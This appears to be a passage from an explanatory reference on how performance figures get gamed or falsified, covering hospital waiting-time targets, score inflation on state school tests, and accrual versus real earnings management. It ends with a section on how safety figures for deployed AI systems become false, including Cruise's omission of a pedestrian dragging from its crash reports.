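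Such separation is rare. In every market for outside audits that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited organization hired the auditor directly. That includes financial accounting, where companies choose and pay the firms that check their books.

### The "audit hole"

Audits also need someone in charge who wants to know whether the figures are accurate. Bevan and Hood use the term "audit hole" for the lack of systematic checks on the data behind the English hospital ratings. One count found nearly 20 bodies that regulated or assessed parts of the health service, in addition to the main ones, but few of them checked whether the reported waiting times were accurate.

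Bevan and Hood call the suspicion that the government preferred not to look "Nelson's eye", after the British admiral who supposedly held a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing an order to retreat. Supervisors of state factories in the Soviet Union similarly tolerated or even encouraged false reports, because they depended on the same production figures as the factories.

The evidence that English ministers deliberately avoided finding false figures is circumstantial, and public auditors did expose some false waiting lists. But Bevan and Hood thought gaps in auditing were growing when they wrote. The government was moving from visits toward self-assessment and readily available data, and had made a commission with no staff based in hospitals responsible for checking data quality. These changes are consistent with ministers not wanting to know about false figures, but also with their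 wanting to save money.

Bevan and Hood propose an independent body to audit performance data, together with random visits. They would also keep some details of the monitoring secret until afterwards, much as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. Visits also let staff tell inspectors about things that are in no record. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely finish a visit without a useful tip from a staff member. Such a tip could reveal an unreported injury, which no sample of the injury log would contain.

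### What a clean audit proves

If figures hold up under independent audits, random rechecks of records and comparisons with outside sources, a government has good reason to believe that they are true. It still doesn't know whether the goal is being met, and stricter checks may even encourage people to meet targets in ways that no auditor can fault.

An English hospital's star rating could be based on accurate figures and still not reflect the quality of its care. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care. They also discuss the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where a very high proportion of children died after heart surgery in the 1990s. The hospital did not try to conceal the deaths. But they would not have lowered its score under the later star ratings, which did not count such deaths. An auditor could have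 checked every figure behind the score and found no errors.

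## What protects against accurate but misleading figures?

A stricter audit would not have helped the follow-up patients at Bristol Eye Hospital, because the hospital's reported waiting times were already accurate. To protect the patients, someone had to check how they were doing or give the hospital less reason to neglect them.

Schools provide the best evidence on both approaches. Many governments reward or punish schools for test scores, and researchers can learn what a score leaves out by giving pupils a different test. A score can leave out a lot because a test of 40 or 50 questions has to represent everything pupils should have learned in a subject.

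### Adding indicators

When American states began to judge schools by reading and math scores, schools gave less attention to science, social studies, art, music and physical education, as Rothstein (2008) describes in *Holding Accountability to Account*. The obvious remedy is to test more subjects, because a school has a reason to teach science again if its science scores count. The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) observes that organizations tend to look for broader sets of measures over time.

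But a new indicator becomes a target too, and anything still unmeasured now has to compete with both. Extending Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to a teacher with three subjects gives an idea of the damage. Suppose that work on each subject makes the others more tiring, to the same degree as in the earlier example, and that the school pays a bonus of 0.5 per unit of effort on whatever it tests. The teacher's effort is then:

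| Subjects with a bonus | Math | History | Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Math | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Math and history | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Adding history to the tests gets history taught but ends the teaching of art. A school that cares little about art would be right to add the test. But a school that values art more than twice as much as either of the other subjects does better by paying no bonuses.

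More indicators also give people more numbers to game. The magazine U.S. News ranks American law schools by reputation, selectivity, graduates' employment, and faculty resources. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) report that some schools cut their full-time places to raise the typical admission score and created make-work jobs for their own graduates. England's star ratings drew on far more indicators, yet Bevan and Hood point out that an organization with the top rating could contain a scandalously poor clinical service, and an organization with the lowest rating could contain an excellent service.

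Some goals are expensive to measure. In 1970 the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what American pupils know, sent trained evaluators to watch 13- and 17-year-olds work out recommendations together, to see whether they could cooperate democratically. According to Rothstein, officials dropped such exercises when the assessment's budget shrank because they thought the exercises were too expensive.

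Other goals are hard even to define. Rothstein cites a 1938 book on city services by Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon, who asked whether a measure of library services should take account of the quality of the books people borrowed, and whether the deaths of infants, workers and the elderly should count equally in a death rate. Even if a city could measure every part of a service, somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each part before combining them into one judgment. Every added indicator requires another such decision, and publishing the weights shows people where effort will raise their score most.

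### A test with no reward attached

A government can also measure something without rewarding it. In Texas in the 1990s, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and, in some cases, their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with the state's results on NAEP, a test that carried no rewards or penalties and that pupils' own teachers did not administer.

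Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color, roughly in line with the rest of the country. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.49 would lift an average pupil to about the 69th percentile of the 1994 class, but a gain of 0.15 only to about the 56th.

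The tests also showed opposite trends in the gap between black and white pupils, which shrank on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP, the national test. By 1998, the gap on the state test was about half the size of the gap on NAEP. Anyone who relied on the state test would have concluded that Texas was reducing this inequality.

A gap of this kind can open even if nobody alters an answer sheet. Suppose a reading curriculum contains 100 skills, and the state test covers the same 20 every year. At first, pupils have mastered 10 of the tested skills and 40 of the other 80, so they score 50%. Teachers then concentrate on the tested skills. A few years later, pupils have mastered 18 of the tested skills but only 36 of the others. They now score 90% on the state test, and an honest regrading would give the same result. But they would score 54% on a test that drew evenly on all 100 skills.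 Researchers call it score inflation when scores rise more than the learning they are supposed to show.

The unrewarded test exposes the inflation because teachers have no reason to prepare for it. NAEP also gives different pupils different samples of its questions, so it can cover far more material than one pupil could be tested on in the time available. Pupils may not try as hard when nothing depends on the result, but Klein and colleagues argue that this should lower scores by about the same amount each year and so not affect the gains.

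### Do the two tests measure the same thing?

The main objection is that the tests cover different material. Texas wrote its test to match its own curriculum, while a national panel decided what NAEP should cover. Pupils whose teachers followed the state curriculum exactly could therefore have learned a great deal that NAEP didn't test. Klein and colleagues responded by asking how different reading and math could be in Texas from elsewhere, but they did not compare the content of the tests in detail. Their response is reasonable for reading but would be a poor one for history.

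The objection is weaker for Kentucky's state test, because its designers meant it to measure similar skills to NAEP. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but slipped slightly on NAEP. Cech (2008) reported in *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB* that Daniel Koretz, a Harvard testing researcher, told a forum the state gains were "bogus". *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that Kentucky teachers credited the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

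*The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (Neal, 2013) tracks pass rates on the regulation section of an American accountancy exam. The pass rate rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010. In 2011 the examiners changed the computer format without significantly changing the material, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth. Neal's explanation is that test-preparation companies had learned to coach candidates for the old format. The new format may also have confused candidates who knew the material well, but that would not explain the earlier rise.

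The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial in Kenya. A Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools, chosen at random from 100, if their pupils did well on district exams. The prizes were worth between 21% and 43% of a typical monthly salary. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) report that pupils in those schools scored higher on the exams used to award the prizes. On separate exams that didn't affect the prizes, the gains were small and could have been due to chance.

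The prize formula gave very low scores to pupils who missed the exam, and about two-thirds of the improvement in scores under the formula came from more pupils taking the exam. Teachers in the prize schools also held more test-preparation sessions, but they set no more homework and were no more likely to turn up for work, although teachers in the area were absent about a fifth of the time. In the second year, the unrewarded exams consisted mostly of fill-in-the-blank questions, while the district exams were almost entirely multiple choice. But gains that come only from getting better at answering multiple-choice questions are a form of score inflation.

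A gap between scores on two tests doesn't show what caused it. Texan teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, and Klein and colleagues could not rule out cheating. Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that researchers have too little evidence for blaming inflated scores on high stakes and test preparation, and have dismissed deliberate cheating by educators as an explanation. A teacher who corrects answer sheets would produce the same gap as one who drills pupils on likely questions, although only the first is misreporting. To tell them apart, someone would also have to check the answer sheets or watch the exam.

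A gap also doesn't mean that the whole gain was false. Fourth-grade math scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations in Texas between 1992 and 1996, much more than in the rest of the country. Another RAND study had found that Texas did well on NAEP compared with other states once researchers allowed for pupils' backgrounds. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* treats the two reports as directly conflicting, but Klein and colleagues reply that the reports addressed different questions. Texan pupils could have been doing well for their circumstances and still have improved much less than the state test suggested.

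Klein and colleagues recommend that states periodically give an outside test, which they call "audit testing". In this reference's terms it is broader measurement, because it doesn't check whether the state scores are correct. NAEP serves this purpose only in part. It tests only a few grades, skips years and produces no scores for individual schools, so it can show that a state's scores are inflated but not which schools inflated them. NAEP would also lose much of its value if officials began to reward schools for doing well on it, and *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (2026) already describes it as low-stakes but not no-stakes.

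States may not want the comparison, since a state school chief who has just announced record results has little to gain from it. Koretz said that officials often refused when researchers asked to study whether a state's scores were inflated.

### Hiding or randomizing what counts

Bevan and Hood would keep the choice of hospital indicators and some details of the monitoring secret until afterward, because they think that publishing every target and how it will be measured almost invites gaming. They apply an argument that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham made in 1830 about entrance tests for the civil service: if pupils don't know which questions will be on an exam, their safest course is to study the whole syllabus. The government could still explain how it chooses the indicators, just as a lottery's rules can be public even though its numbers are unpredictable.

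Ederer and colleagues worked out when this would help. In their model, an agent has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer doesn't. The employer announces two pay formulas, each favoring a different task, and commits to choosing between them at random. The agent has to divide work between the tasks without knowing which formula will apply.

For example, suppose a manager has ten hours to divide between two tasks and earns one point per unit of work, but only on the task that the draw selects. An hour produces 1.1 units on the easy task and 1 unit on the hard one. Spending all ten hours on the easy task earns either 11 points or nothing, an average of 5.5. Spending five hours on each earns either 5.5 or 5, an average of 5.25. A manager who dislikes risk will give up a quarter of a point on average to avoid the chance of earning nothing, but one who doesn't mind risk will put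 all ten hours into the easy task, and the draw will have no effect.

The lottery also costs the employer more, because people who dislike risk want more pay to accept it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some open scheme is better if the agent has no private knowledge about which task is easier, if the agent is too comfortable with risk to work on both, or if the employer has little need for a balance between them. Hidden weights are more likely to be better when the agent strongly dislikes risk and finds one task only slightly easier. These results come from a model, and Bevan and Hood's proposal is an argument by analogy, so neither is evidence from a hospital that worked under hidden targets. A lottery also spreads effort only across tasks that somebody might reward, so it does nothing for work that nobody can measure.

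Hidden criteria may also be unfair. A manager who loses a job over an unannounced indicator has good reason to complain, and it is hard to improve without knowing what to improve. Bevan and Hood answer that random monitoring violates only a very extended version of transparency. Their answer is fairly persuasive if the government publishes every indicator it might use and then draws some of them, because hospitals know everything they may be judged on. It is much less persuasive if the list is secret.

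Neal adds that completely unpredictable tests can't show whether anyone has improved. If the 2012 test shares no questions with earlier tests, and nobody has tried them out on other pupils, a higher average could mean that pupils knew more or that the questions were easier. Testing agencies therefore reuse questions or try them out beforehand. In many systems, 20% or more of the previous year's questions appear again. Teachers can coach pupils on those questions, and Neal thinks it is practically impossible to keep either the questions or the guidelines for writing them secret when the stakes are high.

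Neal proposes running two systems. A predictable test with low stakes would track what pupils know from year to year. A separate high-stakes test would use new questions in varied formats and would only rank pupils against others who had started at a similar level, which is enough to compare their teachers. Hospitals could have a similar arrangement. The government would measure and publish every indicator each year but randomly choose which ones affected managers' jobs. Managers would get the information they needed to improve, though the government would have to pay for many measurements that it didn't use to judge anyone.

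### Lowering the stakes

In 2001 the Welsh government weakened the incentives instead, by ending the publication of league tables of schools' exam results. England kept publishing them. *Abolishing school league tables in Wales* (Burgess, 2011) summarizes a study that matched each Welsh secondary school with a similar English one and compared pupils' progress before and after the change. Welsh pupils lost an average of about two grades each across their GCSEs, the exams that pupils in both countries take at around 16. This is equivalent to getting a D instead of a B in one subject. The quarter of schools whose pupils had the best earlier results seemed unaffected, as did the quarter with the least local poverty. The poorest schools and those with the weakest intakes fell furthest behind.

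Some of the difference could have come from England, where schools still had a reason to coach pupils for GCSEs. That coaching may have inflated English results, which would make the Welsh loss look larger than it was. Burgess therefore turns to PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that schools have little reason to prepare for. Wales had fallen further behind England on that test too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Welsh schools had given up exam drill for a broader education. But PISA compares whole countries, and Burgess accepts that many other things affected the results. The PISA results support the claim that Welsh pupils learned less, but not the exact figure of two grades.

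Lowering the stakes therefore has a drawback, which is likely to be greatest where organizations would make little effort without pressure. It is better than adding measures when the neglected work is valuable, competes with the measured work for the same time, and is too difficult or expensive to measure well. Rothstein quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson on diplomats, whose results are often vague or impossible to observe. Paying diplomats by the number of dinners they attend might lead them to attend more dinners and do less diplomacy, so a government would do better to pay them a salary.

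A clerk can count overdue follow-up appointments as easily as overdue first appointments, so an indicator for follow-ups would probably have protected patients at Bristol's eye hospital better than abolishing the waiting-time target. The hospital would still have had too few appointments, but the delays would have been visible, and the hospital would have had less reason to make follow-up patients bear all of them.

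Stakes can also be lowered without being removed. *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005) recommends targets that schools can attain, along with redesigned tests, several measures and a role for professional judgment. If good teaching is enough to meet a target, teachers have less reason to look for shortcuts. Koretz adds that better alternatives will need experiments and rigorous evaluation, because they go beyond what researchers have established.

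### Inspectors who can look at anything

Extra indicators, unrewarded tests and lotteries all require someone to decide in advance what to measure. An inspector who is free to look around can notice a problem that nobody had thought to measure. Bevan and Hood suggest that a visit might have uncovered the deaths among children who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, because what was happening distressed the staff.

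Bevan and Hood also discuss Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. The public inquiry recommended statistical monitoring of deaths among family doctors' patients, which would have identified him in 1988 if applied to the historical data. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. They argue that if he had known the threshold for triggering an investigation, he would probably have stayed below it. They admit that personal contact is also far from foolproof, since Shipman dealt with patients face to face for more than twenty years.

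Judgment has its own weaknesses. Neal cites considerable evidence that people who evaluate workers by observation are often lenient or play favorites. One remedy Neal offers is to make evaluators rank schools against each other, so they can't rate every school above average. Ranking would limit general leniency, but an evaluator could still put a favorite at the top, and even the top-ranked school might not be good enough.

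Inspection is also expensive and infrequent. When Bevan and Hood wrote, the body that accredits American hospitals had been trying since the 1990s to monitor them continuously through indicators, but it still relied mainly on an inspection every three years. A hospital that knows the date can prepare for weeks, which is one reason to make visits at random. If jobs or money depend on the inspector's grade, managers will learn what inspectors usually ask to see, so the next inspector has to be free to ask for something else.

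## Does stopping false figures push people toward distorted behavior?

When an audit stops a hospital from recording waits as shorter than they were, its managers still have a target to meet. They might treat patients faster, as the government hoped, or miss the target and take the blame. But they might also meet it in ways that harm patients the target doesn't cover, in which case the audit has replaced misreporting with distorted behavior.

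In Gujarat, the dirtiest factories cut their pollution when audits became honest. Company accounts are the best place to check whether stopping false figures can instead lead people to distort their behavior, because researchers have tried to measure both misreporting and distorted behavior in the same companies.

### Two ways to rescue a bad year

Suppose a company normally has sales of $100 and expenses of $60, for a profit of $40. One year its sales drop to $90, which would leave a profit of $30. Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025) use this example in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* to compare two ways the company could still report $40.

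Accrual management changes the bookkeeping. An accrual records income or an expense in a different period from the one in which cash changes hands. For example, a company that sells on credit must estimate how much money its customers will never pay. If its managers deliberately set that estimate $10 too low, the reported profit rises back to $40. The customers still don't pay, so the $10 loss appears in the next year's accounts.

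Real earnings management changes the business. The managers cancel $10 of advertising and accurately report a profit of $40. The next year, fewer customers come, and sales are $15 below normal.

| | Year before | Bad year | Year after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers do nothing | $40 | $30 | $40 | $110 |
| Accrual management | $40 | $40 | $30 | $110 |
| Real earnings management | $40 | $40 | $25 | $105 |

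The $15 is a reasonable assumption, because a well-run company wouldn't have bought advertising that brought in less than it cost. Accrual management moves profit from one year to another, while real earnings management loses some of it.

An honest recount of the bad year would give $30 under accrual management and $40 under real earnings management, so the first looks like misreporting and the second like distorted behavior. The match between accrual management and misreporting is only approximate, because accrual management is often legal. *Earnings Management* cites the accounting researchers Patricia Dechow and Douglas Skinner, who distinguish it from fraud on the grounds that both are intended to distort a company's reported finances but only fraud breaks the accounting rules. Two honest accountants could estimate bad debts differently, and a manager who picks the lowest defensible estimate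 is much like a hospital that counts a trolley as a bed.

Cohen and Zarowin (2008), in *Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management Activities around Seasoned Equity Offerings*, quote a survey in which 80% of executives said they would cut spending on research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. Such cuts and delays are attractive partly because an auditor is more likely to question an accounting estimate than a decision to advertise less, which may look like ordinary good management.

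Timing also affects the choice, because managers have to cut spending during the year but can still adjust accruals after it ends. If a manager relies on accruals alone and the shortfall turns out to be too big for them to cover, it is too late to cut spending. Zang (2012), in *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, found that managers chose between the methods according to their relative costs, and adjusted accruals based on how much real earnings management they had already done.

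### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In July 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act required chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' accounts. Managers also had to vouch for the controls behind the figures, and auditors had to check the managers' claims. These requirements made it riskier to manipulate accruals, but companies could still freely cut their research budgets.

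Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, looked for a switch between the two methods in 8,157 American companies from 1987 to 2005. Their data covered 87,217 firm-years, each of which is one company's results for one year. They couldn't observe what managers intended, so they looked for unusual figures. For accruals, they started from an accounting identity:

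accruals = profit − cash flow from operations

They then predicted each company's accruals from its sales growth, property and equipment, using the pattern in its industry that year. They treated the part the prediction didn't explain as discretionary, meaning managers had probably chosen it.

They measured real earnings management in a similar way, by looking for unusual production costs, cash flow, and spending on research, advertising and administration. Production costs are a clue because a factory that makes more than it can sell spreads its fixed costs over more units, so the goods it sells appear cheaper to make.

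Discretionary accruals grew to a peak during the scandals of 2000 and 2001, then fell after the Act. On average, they exceeded their long-run trend by 2.7% of company assets in the scandal years and were 1.5% below it afterward. Discretionary spending fell from 0.8% of assets above its trend to 1.1% below it, and production costs rose. Among companies that had only just avoided a loss, discretionary accruals fell from 7.3% of assets before the Act to 5.2% after it, while a combined measure of real earnings management rose.

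A switch from one method to the other would look roughly like that, but the timing doesn't fit very well. The combined measure of real earnings management was already 0.033 above trend in 2000 and 2001, compared with 0.041 after the Act. Once the researchers allowed for executive pay, economic growth and a few other factors, the two figures were 0.031 and 0.032. So most of the rise came before the Act, when accrual management was at its peak. The stock market also turned down in 2000, and companies with less money cut their advertising even when they aren't trying to inflate their profits. The researchers don't credit the Act alone, because the scandals had also made investors, auditors and managers more careful. They also can't say whether the total amount of manipulation changed.

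Their measures are also rough. Of the 12 companies they examined with very large discretionary accruals, more than half had written off assets or restructured, and the rest had merged or grown quickly. Still, all but one of the companies in the accounting scandals were in the top tenth for discretionary accruals, which supports the measure. The combined measure of real earnings management is harder to defend because it adds its three parts together. Cutting research lowers one part and overproducing raises another, so a company that did both could look normal.

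Cohen and colleagues also found that companies with more discretionary accruals tended to score lower on real earnings management, which they take as a sign that companies substitute one for the other. Some of this correlation is built into the measures, because higher cash flow means lower accruals for a given profit, and cash flow is part of the measure of real earnings management.

Cohen and Zarowin studied 1,511 sales of new shares, when a company has an obvious reason to look profitable, and found a similar shift after the Act. They also compared companies and found that the choice of method depended on how much room a company had left to manipulate accruals and how risky that was, judging by its auditor, the number of analysts following it and its chance of being sued. This comparison is better evidence that managers weigh one method against the other, because it doesn't depend only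 on what changed in 2002. Elamer, in *Is there a trade-off between accrual-based and real earnings management activities*, likewise sums up earlier research as suggesting that good auditors restrain accrual management but inadvertently lead to more real earnings management. Companies choose their auditors, though, so those with good auditors may differ in other ways.

### Later studies of the same companies

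Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the analysis by Cohen and colleagues with different samples, definitions and statistical models, and extended it beyond 2005. They report "mixed success" in reproducing the original results. Many of the conclusions held, but the two trends depended on some of the choices researchers made, and the substitution between the methods was weaker after the Act. They warn against assuming that companies replace one method with the other.

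Espahbodi, Espahbodi and colleagues (2022) disagree more sharply. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, which covers 1996 to 2018, found that both kinds of manipulation fell soon after the new rules. Accrual management later returned to its old level, while real earnings management stayed lower. The longer period doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since the two teams also differ on the first few years after the Act. If Espahbodi and colleagues are right, the new rules didn't push companies into cutting research, and the main problem was that they stopped deterring accrual management.

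Other researchers doubt that the two methods are alternatives. Li (2017), in *Is there a Trade-Off between Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management?*, concludes that they complement each other. Hua and Skomra (2024), in *Earnings Management by Firms in the SEC’s Pilot Program*, studied companies that the American stock market regulator had selected for a trial of new rules, and found that managers' choices did not fully follow the relative costs of the two methods.

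Researchers also disagree on a more basic question, whether the usual measures detect manipulation. Gerakos and colleagues describe an objection by the accounting researcher Ray Ball, who finds it implausible that academics can detect widespread manipulation in published accounts when auditors, who see far more, apparently can't. They try to address this objection by looking at what happens to profits afterward. The reversal should appear in the next period's accruals if managers manipulated accruals, but mainly in the next period's cash if they cut useful spending.

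They compared companies whose annual profit rose slightly without any growth in sales with companies whose profit and sales both rose, and found signs of both methods. But among companies that only just met analysts' forecasts for the fourth quarter, they found signs of accrual management alone. They attribute this to managers having little time to change how a business runs in the last weeks of a quarter. This suggests that a stricter audit is less likely to distort the work if people discover late that they will miss a target.

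Together, the studies provide good evidence that managers use both methods, and fair evidence that some choose between them based on cost. The evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act caused a general switch is much weaker, because the result depends on which researchers' measures and years one uses.

Evidence from company accounts may also understate the danger in other settings. When a company cuts useful advertising, its profits usually suffer later, so the same indicator eventually shows some of the damage. At Bristol Eye Hospital, missed follow-ups would not have worsened the waiting times for first appointments, however many there were.

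### Adding false reports to the two-task example

The earlier example of a worker with one measured and one unmeasured task, each of which makes the other more tiring, can show when substitution should happen. Suppose the worker can now also add f false units to the report, so the reported figure is e₁ + f, where e₁ is effort on the measured task. Falsification carries a risk, which costs the worker:

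cost of falsification = ½kf²

The number k is the strictness of the audit. Because f is squared, each extra false unit is riskier than the last.

Suppose first that the worker gets a bonus of b for every reported unit. The worker adds false units until the risk of one more, kf, is equal to the bonus:

f = b/k

With a bonus of 0.5, raising k from 0.5 to 3 cuts the false units from 1 to 0.17. Real effort stays at 1.33 on the measured task and 0.33 on the other, because an hour of real work earns the same bonus however many false units the worker reports. In this case a stricter audit reduces misreporting without increasing distortion.

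Now replace the bonus with a threshold target. The worker must report at least 2 units, and the penalty for missing the target is so large that the worker will always meet it. Every false unit that the audit removes now has to be replaced with a real one. The worker balances the risk of the last false unit against the burden of the last real one, and for this example the balance comes out at:

f = 1 / (k + 0.75)

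Measured effort is then 2 − f, and unmeasured effort is half of f:

| Audit | False units | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Value if the tasks matter equally | Value if the unmeasured task matters three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax (k = 0.5) | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Strict (k = 3) | 0.27 | 1.73 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 2.13 |
| Perfect | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

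The stricter audit removes two-thirds of the false units, but also two-thirds of the unmeasured work. A worker who could report 0.80 units without doing them had energy left for the unmeasured task. Each extra unit of measured work reduces unmeasured work by half a unit, so if the goal gives unmeasured work more than twice the weight of measured work, a stricter audit on its own makes things worse.

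One remedy is to tighten the audit and also require the worker to keep effort on the unmeasured task at 0.40. With k at 3, the worker would then report 0.30 false units, do 1.70 units of measured work and still put 0.40 into the other task. This is better than the lax audit whatever weights one uses, but it's only possible if someone can start measuring the second task.

The worker might also give up on the target. Meeting it costs the worker 0.27 under the lax audit and 0.53 under the strict one, in the same units as the other costs. If the penalty for missing it were only 0.40, the worker would meet the target under the lax audit but abandon it under the strict one. Effort would return to 0.67 on each task, and the report would be honest. A minister would see performance collapse, though someone who cared mostly about the unmeasured task would be better off than before.

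Even with a steady bonus, a stricter audit could affect the work indirectly, by giving the employer a reason to rely more on the figure. If both tasks matter equally, the best bonus for the employer and worker combined is 0.2 under the lax audit and 0.4 under the strict one. Raising it to 0.4 would cut effort on the unmeasured task from 0.53 to 0.40. This loss is a harm if the employer overlooked the unmeasured task when setting the bonus, but not if the employer took the loss into account.

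Substitution is therefore most likely when people have to reach a fixed figure, can still change how they work before the deadline, and would have to take the extra effort from other valuable work. If the measured task makes that other work easier, replacing false units with real ones helps both.

The numbers in this example are invented, so it can show how substitution might happen but not how often it does. It also leaves out the cost of the audit, the damage that lying does to an organization where others are honest and, most importantly, the value of knowing the truth. Under the lax audit, the person in charge believes that the worker has done 2 units when the true figure is 1.20. If they knew the true figure, they could hire another worker, lower the target or warn the people who depend on the work.

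### What the truth is worth

False accounts can lead to bad decisions inside a company as well as outside it. *Does Earnings Management Affect Firms' Investment Decisions?* studied American companies from 1978 to 2002 that were investigated for accounting irregularities, were sued over their accounts or corrected them. These companies invested far too much in fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, while they were misreporting, but not afterward. They may have made better decisions because they had better information, though being caught misreporting may also have made it harder to raise money for new factories.

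Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina (2022), in *Information Versus Investment*, try to weigh the value of accurate accounts against the harm from distorted investment. They modeled an economy where managers gain from reaching an earnings target and can reach it by lying or by changing how much they spend on, for example, research and advertising. When investors learn less from a company's reported earnings, the company has to pay more to raise money. The researchers fitted the model to data on American companies, including data on later corrections to their accounts.

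In the model, harsher penalties for lying help at first. Managers lie less, investors learn more from the accounts, and companies can raise money more cheaply. But as penalties keep rising, managers distort their investment more, until reported profits are accurate but reveal less about a company's long-term value. The best penalty for society is about 2.6 times the estimated penalty companies faced after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the best penalty for company value is about 2.3 times that estimate.

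In the model, penalties extreme enough to stop all lying would lower the average company's value by 5.7%. The public would gain slightly, by about 0.1%, because companies would invest more on average and everyone benefits from the new products that investment creates.

The 5.7% describes an extreme that no regulator is close to, so it isn't an argument against stricter audits. The researchers put the chance of detecting a false report at only about 1.3% a year. They also estimate that the Act mostly increased the consequences of getting caught without making detection meaningfully more likely. In their model, penalties were still too weak. The exact numbers deserve some caution. For most of the 21 statistics used to fit the model, its values differ from the real ones by more than chance would explain, though the researchers consider few of those differences large enough to matter.

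In their data, companies also spent about 2.5% less on research, advertising and similar items in periods when they were misreporting. This is consistent with the finding that such companies built too many factories, because accounting rules spread the cost of a factory over many years. Cancelling one does little for this year's profit, whereas a dollar cut from research usually counts at once. The spending cuts suggest that managers under pressure often lie and cut useful spending at the same time, so catching the lie may also expose a company that is neglecting its future.

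Stricter checks can backfire in another way, even if nobody changes how they run the business. *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2016) models a company that faces both an auditor, who examines its accounts broadly, and a regulator, who checks only whether they follow the rules. A moderately effective regulator makes the auditor work harder, because the auditor is afraid of missing something. A very effective one deters so much manipulation that the auditor relaxes and misses honest errors that the regulator doesn't look for, so the accounts can become less reliable. This too is a result from a model, in which a company is still worth more under perfect enforcement than under none.

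Terry and colleagues also modeled what happens when managers can still lie but have no reason to reach or smooth an earnings figure. Company value rose by 2.4%, whereas it fell by 5.7% when managers kept those incentives and could no longer lie. The researchers doubt that any real company could remove such incentives entirely, because shareholders can't watch everything their managers do. But a board that is about to tighten its audits could at least stop paying bonuses that depend on very small differences in profit.

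## How do safety figures for deployed AI systems become false?

Someone can falsify a safety figure for an AI system on purpose, which is usually how a company's reported profit becomes false. But a safety figure can also become false without anyone intending it, because software does much of the counting and some of the evidence comes from the AI model itself.

Suppose a company publishes how often its customer-service chatbot gives dangerous advice. The developer of the underlying model may know about a fault and not mention it. The company keeps the logs and decides which conversations to count. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so a program called a classifier flags those that seem to break the rules. Staff may then ask the model why it gave the advice and copy its answer into the incident report as the cause.

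Lying, omission, delay and measurement error can each make a safety figure wrong. Lying means reporting something one knows to be untrue, and it is the only one of the four that requires an intent to deceive. A report can mislead by omission when every sentence in it is true but something important is missing. Delay makes a figure false until the late reports arrive. With measurement error, people honestly report readings from a faulty instrument.

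### Cruise's missing twenty feet

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that developed the cars and ran the service. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Cruise's first written report, filed the next day, described the collision but not the dragging, which its employees already knew about. The follow-up report, due within ten days, also left out the dragging.

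A count of Cruise's crashes would still have been correct, since the company had reported this crash. But the dragging mattered most for judging the software, because a human driver who had just hit someone would probably not have moved the car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. The fine was part of an agreement with federal prosecutors in which Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The payments totaled about $2.1 million, little for a company of that size. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, and within days the company stopped running driverless cars everywhere.

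Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. It did not find that employees intended to deceive regulators. Staff had planned to show officials a video of the crash without describing it, but connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing all of it. That could explain a confused meeting, but it does little to explain two written reports. Cruise's admission to prosecutors is better evidence about the reports than the findings of a firm it was paying.

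### Tesla's late crash reports

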